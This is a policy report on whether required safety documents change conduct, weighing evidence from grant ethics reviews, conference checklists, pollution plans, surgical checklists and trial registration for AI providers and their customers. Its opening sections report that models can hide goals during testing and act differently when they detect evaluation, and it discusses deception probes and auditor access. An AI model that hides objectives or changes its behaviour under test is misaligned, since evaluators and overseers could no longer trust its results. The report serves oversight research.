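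One proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors to list each safety claim with its evidence. Authors could show dangerous material to reviewers in confidence. If they couldn't share the evidence even with reviewers, they could still mention the claim but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. A provider could easily copy this requirement, and a list of ten claims with evidence would be much easier to check than two hundred pages of prose.

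Behavioural tests can't verify some safety claims, no matter how many are run. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a model which hides a goal during testing produces the same test results as a model without that goal. Tests can show that a model has an ability, since one working toxin design is enough, and they can measure properties such as bias. They can't show that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives, though Seth and Sankarapu find that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence of this. This is a practical concern because the International AI Safety Report, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concluded in 2026 that models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

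Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. One method uses probes, small programs that learn to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 answers in 100,000 were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them and also flag about 999 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't mature enough to settle the matter. Until they are, a provider that demands proof that a model has no hidden objectives will get assurances that nobody can verify. It would do better to ask about specific abilities and safeguards.

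### What auditors need

What an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of questions they could ask and their compute. More questions and more compute helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to the internals was decisive when the developer might substitute an answer to a different question.

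An auditor trying to detect lies by four language models got most of the benefit from access to a single layer of each model's internal activity. On kinds of lie the auditor hadn't trained on, more computing capacity helped, but more access didn't always help.

In the first two experiments, the researchers trained the small models themselves and, unlike a real auditor, knew the right answers. The results still suggest that a company that won't open up its model could negotiate to let auditors ask more questions or use more computing time instead, and that for some claims the audit would be nearly as good.

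Auditors often get little of any of these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers. At the middle, they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they can see all of them and retrain the model. The time allowed before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

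According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deep access. Charnock and colleagues warn that these evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. They think companies can manage most of this risk, for instance by letting evaluators run tests through a controlled interface without holding the weights.

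Newer chips may also help through confidential computing, which could let Larch and an evaluator run an agreed test on a protected part of the hardware, with each learning only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this already works for some purposes, though perhaps not against a determined government. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that the methods still needed testing in real data centres. Such a system would stop Larch from inventing a score, but it wouldn't show whether the test was good.

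### Attestation, audit and inspection

The illustrative costs below assume $1,500 per person per working day, three auditors for 20 days, and two inspectors who stay with the customer for a year of 220 working days.

| Check | Cost for one customer | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | A few hours of staff time | Little by itself; with billing records, a false statement about compute | Honest mistakes, and lies about purpose or safeguards |
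| Outside audit | $90,000 | Weak tests, scores without evidence, and dangerous abilities that the auditors manage to bring out | Changes after the audit, and anything the customer or the model hides |
| Inspection | $660,000 a year | Whether staff follow the documented process, and tests or changes that the customer didn't report | Hidden objectives that no known method can find |

The audit would cost about half a percent of what Larch spends on chips, so cost is a weak reason to skip it. A shortage of qualified auditors is probably the bigger obstacle.

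Attestation takes little work at first because it leaves the checking for later. OpenAI relies on it when cybersecurity customers warrant that their answers are true, and research funders rely on something similar when applicants do their own ethics assessments. A signature gives the provider clear grounds to act if it learns the answers were false, and may deter a customer with a lot to lose from lying. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board is right that self-reporting can't replace outside checks.

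An auditor with good access can learn far more, though the public may not be able to check the auditor's work. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The Anthropic report relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. In November 2026, METR published another study using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is still better than trusting Anthropic about itself.

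UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to go further by putting evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees, so that they could see whether a company follows its own safety rules. That might work for the few largest developers, but a cloud company couldn't do it for every customer, and a law that forced it to search customers' data could face a constitutional challenge.

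An outside audit seems the better choice for a customer like Larch. Biosecurity specialists could test the finished model before launch and send the cloud company a signed result, so its own staff would not have to assess toxins. The cloud company should choose the specialists and add their fee to Larch's bill, because auditors who depend on Larch for their next job have a reason to be lenient.

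## Whether a required process changes conduct

Even if a provider could check everything its customers wrote, it would still need to know whether writing it changed how they acted. The evidence suggests that a required process can change what people do, mainly when an expert reads the document early and can withhold something the writer wants. But the effects are often modest, and nobody appears to have measured them for customers of cloud companies or model providers. The closest evidence comes from AI researchers seeking grants, while the best measurements come from factories and hospitals, where harm is easier to count.

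### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, Stanford University has required researchers to complete an Ethics and Society Review before it releases money from some of its AI grants. American universities already review risks to people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those reviewers should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A team that trains a surveillance model on public photographs might therefore face no review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the new review to fill this gap. They attached it to grants because researchers are often short of money, which gives a university unusual leverage.

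Applicants send a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then explain how researchers in their field should reduce those risks and how their own design does so. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part of the statement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

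The funder selects proposals on scientific grounds and sends only those to the review. At least two panellists read each proposal, including an expert in the broad field and someone with a different perspective, such as a philosopher or a sociologist. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then either clears the project or asks the researchers to respond, which can take several rounds. It can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

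One team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting one of the review's chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data, but still did not address what might happen after someone commercialised the sensors. It eventually promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this.

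The panel turned a vague assurance into a promise that anyone could check by reading the papers. That is progress, but an employer could still build the sensor without the protections, and it is unclear whether the team changed the sensor or only agreed to write about it.

### What changed in the first year

The review handled 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) at least once. It eventually supported every project.

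Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed-grant projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% said Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 37% to 77%. The survey also left out the large grants, where the panel had asked for the most.

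Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change. One of them was thinking of rebuilding the project around privacy, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to affect their projects, which had barely started. Five said it had changed nothing, and the last said it might have changed something if the team had not already collected the data that worried the panel.

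The panel raised risks that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a reply. Some of the benefit seems to have come before anyone read the statements. One engineer said the team had spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel.

This evidence comes from researchers' own accounts. Nobody recorded their plans or attitudes beforehand, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without the review. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so they may have been more willing than most to change their plans. Respondents who hoped for another grant also had a reason to be polite, although not all the responses were favorable. Everyone said they would go through the review again, but 37% of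 those whose proposals passed the first time would do so only if required.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research money. One project resembled the chemistry product that Alder and Birch were selling. The researchers wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and examples in the review's instructions helped them see that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted more, so the researchers consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help.

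In that example, the process led people to do more than it required. But Stanford chose the example for a letter encouraging the National Science Foundation, a federal funder, to adopt a similar process, so it may not be typical.

No later study of the review's effects appears to exist. Stanford still uses it, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* calls for a one-page statement from anyone applying for a grant of up to $75,000. Grantees must file a final report on their findings, impact and publications, but the listed contents don't include whether they kept their promises to the panel. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to look at this every year. Stanford now has several years of written promises and finished projects, which it could compare with very little effort.

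### Requirements that come with publication

AI conferences also ask researchers to think about harm, but usually after they have finished the work. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper because of the statement alone.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for theoretical work. The average statement was 169 words long, and words for benefits were more common than words for harms. Some authors took the task seriously, and the longest statement, about OpenAI's GPT-3 model, had more than 4,000 words.

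*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." More than 75% thought the statement played no part in the decision on their paper.

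The same conference had a separate ethics review that could affect acceptance. By the organisers' own account, of 13 papers that went through it that year, they rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors make changes. Authors who wrote a weak impact statement faced no such requirement.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions on topics such as safeguards and societal impact, and justify their answers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied a similar checklist at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The EMNLP checklist is partly based on the NeurIPS one, and the conference published the answers for its 2025 papers.

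In the main track, 53% of authors did not answer yes when the checklist asked whether they had discussed their work's potential risks. When authors answered "no" to a question that called for an explanation, 44.9% gave ten words or fewer, or nothing. In 281 of the 1,809 checklists (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that they had created no data or software and then that they had documented it. Word counts are a crude test, since "We only used public data" can be a good answer, but the contradictions suggest that many authors filled in the checklists carelessly and that nobody made them correct the mistakes.

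Getting authors to include a section is much easier than getting them to think about it. According to *What Limits Us?* (2026), only 0.60% of papers at EMNLP and its sister conference ACL lacked the separate limitations section that the organisers had required since 2022. More than half of those papers discussed their limitations elsewhere.

AI can also help people produce better answers without doing better work. For *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered NeurIPS authors a GPT-4 tool to check their checklist answers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and more than 70% of those who answered a later survey said they would revise their paper or checklist. In the 40 papers that authors ran through the tool twice, the justifications for their answers tended to get longer. But the tool also gave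 better scores when the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications, including with invented claims. A model provider that used AI to grade safety documents would have the same problem unless it also checked the facts.

The best evidence on what happens after reviewers object comes from another AI conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics concerns. They traced 446 of these to later versions and compared those with the flagged ones.

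| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| The research methods, or procedures such as consent and data access | 76 |

So 83% did not change the research itself. Nishi and colleagues also read the full discussions for 25 cases and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. One author they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process."

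The other 17% doesn't measure the effect of ethics flags, because some authors would have made those changes anyway. The study would also miss a team that abandoned a dangerous project after a flag, which might be the most important change. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so some authors may have been right to ignore it. Still, the result is what one would expect if people respond to reviewers mainly while the reviewers control something they want.

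### What applicants leave out

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, reviewed proposals for ethical issues before it paid out grants. Applicants filled in a checklist of possible issues, such as experiments on people or animals, personal data and military uses, but the checklist had no separate heading for AI. If a proposal did well in the scientific evaluation, outside experts then did their own ethics check.

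Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, compared the issues applicants declared with those experts found in 4,936 proposals that the experts approved on conditions. Applicants declared 8,002 issues (1.6 per proposal), while the experts found 18,283 (3.7 per proposal). In the physical sciences and engineering, which included computing, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants declared.

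This overstates how much applicants usually miss, because Buljan and colleagues left out another 3,546 proposals that raised no issues or had already addressed them properly. The experts' list is also imperfect, because many of the extra issues concerned work outside the EU or health and safety rules, which often involve legal paperwork that applicants may not have considered an ethical matter.

*Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) covers one part of the same programme and reports only slight differences between applicants and experts. But its tables give each type of issue as a share of all the issues raised. Those shares would be identical even if experts found twice as many issues of every type, so they can't show whether applicants missed half of them.

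Applicants had little to gain by hiding an issue, since declaring one didn't affect their scientific score. A provider that relies on customers to list their own risks should therefore expect even honest customers to miss many that an outside expert would catch.

The experts' conditions went into the grant contract, but for two of the three types of grant, more than 99% of the required documents were due after the researchers had signed it. The experts asked for a later check on 369 of the 4,936 projects, or 7.5%. Neither study measured whether researchers did anything differently as a result.

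### Factories that had to write a plan

By the early 1990s, 14 American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to plan how to cut pollution. A factory had to study where it used the chemicals and look for ways to use or release less of them. In Massachusetts, for example, a certified planner had to approve the plan, but the factory could keep the full plan on site and did not have to carry it out.

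State planning laws for factories are an almost pure process requirement, and their effect could be measured because large US factories already had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) used these reports to follow about 31,000 factories and compared the changes in states with and without planning laws. Factories that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The difference lasted for about six years and then disappeared.

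Both parts of that result seem plausible. An engineer who has to trace every pound of solvent may find a leaking valve or a cheaper cleaning method. After a few years, the factory has made the easy changes, and the next plan mostly repeats the last one.

The main doubt is whether the laws caused the difference. States chose whether to adopt them, and a state concerned enough about pollution to pass a planning law may also have pressed factories in other ways. Bennear could adjust for differences that stayed constant, but less easily for a political change that coincided with the law. The factories also reported their own data. A factory that used less than a certain amount of a chemical did not have to report it, so a small cut in use could remove all its remaining pollution from the figures. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported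 decline in Massachusetts.

Even if the true effect was half as large, it would be a good result for a plan that nobody had to carry out. This is the best evidence that required planning can do more than produce paperwork.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization publishes a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room.

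Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. Staff carried out all six basic safety steps for 57% of patients, up from 34%. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching, so the checklist may not account for all of the improvement.

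Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it for nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

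After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 9% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. Deaths therefore almost certainly didn't halve in Ontario as they had in the first eight hospitals, but the checklist could still have prevented one death in ten. Three months may also have been too short for staff to get used to the checklist, and Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room to reduce it.

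Another possible explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the checklist every time, but on average the teams carried out four of the 13 items required before the first cut. Nobody knows whether teams in Ontario's hospitals skipped as many items, but the hospitals' reports wouldn't have shown it if they had.

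A better-designed trial in Norway found that the checklist can reduce complications. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) compared surgical departments at two hospitals that had started using the checklist with those still waiting for it. The departments started one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell overall, but that could have been chance. Staff in the trial had training and support, which Ontario's reporting rule did not guarantee.

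These studies suggest that the same 19 items can be useful or nearly useless, depending on how people carry them out. If a model provider took a safety review that worked for a few enthusiastic customers and required it of every customer, it might well get the same result as Ontario.

### Medical trials that had to declare their aims

A medical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and a few will usually look good by chance. If a heart drug didn't prevent heart attacks, its developers might emphasise that it lowered blood pressure. Trial registration makes this harder by requiring researchers to state publicly, before they enrol patients, what they will measure. The American register opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in time.

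In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on another outcome related to heart disease, so they might have looked successful if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

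This is a large change, but other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. Kaplan and Irvin had no comparison group of unregistered trials from the same years, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes.

Registration also hasn't stopped researchers from changing which outcomes they report. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 properly registered trials. Where they could assess the effect of the change, it usually favoured a statistically significant result. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials as they came out in five leading medical journals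 and wrote to the journals about 58 with misreported outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

Part of the problem is that reviewers often don't check papers against the trial register. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013), a survey of journal reviewers, found that only about a third had done so. Outsiders such as Goldacre could find the changes years later only because the register is public and dated.

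### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the EMNLP checklist because nobody measured conduct under it. It counts the surgical checklist twice because Ontario used it very differently from the first eight hospitals.

| Case | Who read it | Could they refuse? | When was it due? | Did anyone check conduct later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | At least two academics | They could advise the funder to refuse | Before the money | Planned, but no results published | 58% reported an influence; four of 16 interviewees named a change |
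| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Reviewers, if they chose to | Not because of the statement alone | With the finished paper | No | Average of 169 words; no measure of conduct |
| ICLR ethics flags | Reviewers, and possibly ethics reviewers | Yes, for that submission | With the finished paper | Not by the original reviewers | 17% of later versions changed methods or procedures |
| Horizon 2020 | Outside experts | Yes, but very rarely | Before the grant, with many documents due later | Experts asked for checks on 7.5% of conditionally approved projects | Experts found 2.3 times as many issues; no measure of conduct |
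| Pollution plans | Factory managers and, in Massachusetts, a certified planner | The planner could refuse to certify | While the factory was running, with regular updates | Yearly public reports of releases | About 30% larger cut in releases, which faded |
| Surgical checklist, first eight hospitals | The surgical team, aloud | The team could stop and fix a problem | During the operation | Researchers recorded safety steps and patients' outcomes | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
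| Surgical checklist, Ontario | The surgical team, in principle | The same | The same | Hospitals reported their own use | No clear change in deaths or complications |
| Trial registration | Anyone, but only a third of reviewers looked | Journals could refuse unregistered trials | Before the first patient | Outsiders compared some papers with the register | Significant benefits fell from 57% to 8% of trials; many still changed outcomes |

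Timing seems to matter more than the power to refuse. At NeurIPS and ICLR, authors had to redo finished work to address a concern, while Stanford's researchers, the factories and the surgical teams could still act on what they found. The power to refuse doesn't explain the results by itself, because ICLR's reviewers had it and most authors still didn't change their research, while factories cut pollution even though officials generally couldn't make them carry out their plans.

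It also seems to help when the people who write or read the document are the ones who do the work. A surgeon who hears that the antibiotics are missing can ask for them immediately. The later measurements probably helped too, since a factory manager who had written a plan knew that the public would see next year's figures. But we can't tell which feature helped most from eight cases that differ in so many ways, and their results aren't on a common scale. The 30% cut in pollution was measured better than the influence that 58% of researchers reported, but it isn't necessarily a smaller effect.

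### From researchers and factories to AI customers

Stanford's experience applies most directly to universities and public facilities that allocate computing time. Their applicants are similar and apply when they can still change their plans, and the facility can withhold computing time as Stanford withholds funding. A national facility that copied the review could reasonably expect to find risks the applicants had missed and change some projects. It could not promise that the projects would be safer, because Stanford hasn't measured whether its review has that effect.

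For a mid-sized company such as Larch or Birch, the factories are a better guide than the academics, because they were businesses with costs to control and many still found improvements when they had to look. But wasting less solvent saves a factory money, while testing a model for another month usually doesn't save a company any, so a planning requirement would probably achieve less where safety is expensive. The effect might also fade faster. A chemical plant changes slowly, while an AI company can replace its model several times a year, and its staff may soon learn to copy the last assessment.

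The comparison is much weaker for a frontier developer. Stanford was offering seed grants to researchers who wrote their own statements, whereas a developer that spends billions of dollars on compute can hire a department to write them. Its cloud company also can't easily afford to refuse it. The largest developers already have safety teams and published frameworks, so they may learn little from writing another document. They could still benefit from an outside reader, as Stanford's applicants did, but only one who knew the field well enough to find something their own experts had missed.

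None of these cases included anyone who wanted to cause the harm. Surgeons want their patients to live, and Stanford's panel could help researchers because they were willing to think about misuse. An extortionist who applies for access to a cybersecurity model will write whatever gets approval, and examples of good safeguards in the instructions will make that easier. A provider has to rely on identity checks and monitoring of how the model is used to guard against such a customer.

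A model provider keeps its influence over a customer for longer than a conference or a grant panel keeps its influence over applicants. ICLR's reviewers lose their influence when they reject a paper, and Stanford loses much of its influence when it pays out the grant. A provider can withdraw access at any time during the contract, so it can check after three months whether the customer has built the safeguard it promised. If it never checks, it should expect some customers to drop their promises, as ICLR's authors did.

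Trial registration also suggests a requirement that a cloud company could impose fairly easily: Larch would file its test plan with a neutral body before training starts, listing the toxin tests it will run and the scores that would worry it. Once the results are published, anyone with access to the plan could see whether Larch had dropped a test or moved a pass mark. The plan might need to stay confidential if it describes dangerous tests, but the neutral body could still publish the filing date and the number of tests. Filing a plan wouldn't make Larch choose good tests, and someone would have to compare the plan with the results.

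### A study that would settle more

A model provider could learn much more by introducing a condition gradually and in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the checklist. Suppose a provider has 1,200 business customers who use its models for chemistry or cybersecurity, and it decides to require a written risk assessment that a specialist will read and can reject. It has too few specialists to start with everyone, so it randomly divides the customers into six groups of 200 and adds one group every two months. The groups still waiting show what customers do without the condition.

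Assigning companies to groups at random would also account for those like Cedar, which rightly change nothing, because there should be about as many of them in the groups with the condition as in those without it. If the groups with the condition remove twice as many dangerous features as the others, the condition is the likely reason.

The provider would need to start measuring before the first group becomes subject to the condition. It could count confirmed cases of misuse on each customer's account and record each product's safeguards. Outside testers could pose as ordinary users and send every product the same dangerous requests at the start and again each time a group joins. Specialists who don't know which customers had faced the condition would then judge which products had become safer.

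Misuse alone would probably be too rare to show whether the condition changes conduct. After the third group joins, 600 customers have the condition and 600 don't. If 2% of customers would normally have a confirmed case of misuse during the period, the provider would expect 12 cases without the condition and, if the condition halved misuse, six with it. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. Design changes should be more common. If 10% of customers without the condition and 20% of those with it improved their safeguards, the numbers would be 60 and 120, and chance would almost never produce that gap.

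The provider would have to monitor all six groups equally closely. If its specialists monitored customers who had filed an assessment more closely, they would find more misuse there, and the condition might seem to have made things worse. When customers leave, the provider should still count them in their original groups. Otherwise the condition could appear to reduce misuse when it had only sent the worst customers to another supplier. The provider can't see what they do there, but it can report how many left and try to find out where they went.

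The provider could also give half of each group an automatic receipt instead of a specialist's decision. If those customers improved their products as much as the ones who received a decision, the improvement would be coming from writing the assessment, and the provider could save the cost of the specialists. If they changed nothing, a law that only required developers to file documents would look much less promising. Splitting the groups would make small effects harder to detect, so the provider would need more customers or a longer study.

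A public computing facility could run a similar study with its research applicants, and would have less commercial reason to hide a disappointing result. There are too few frontier developers for randomly assigned groups to yield much evidence. Instead, evaluators with access to a frontier developer's internal plans could record what it intends to test and release before it writes the required document, then compare that with what it does.
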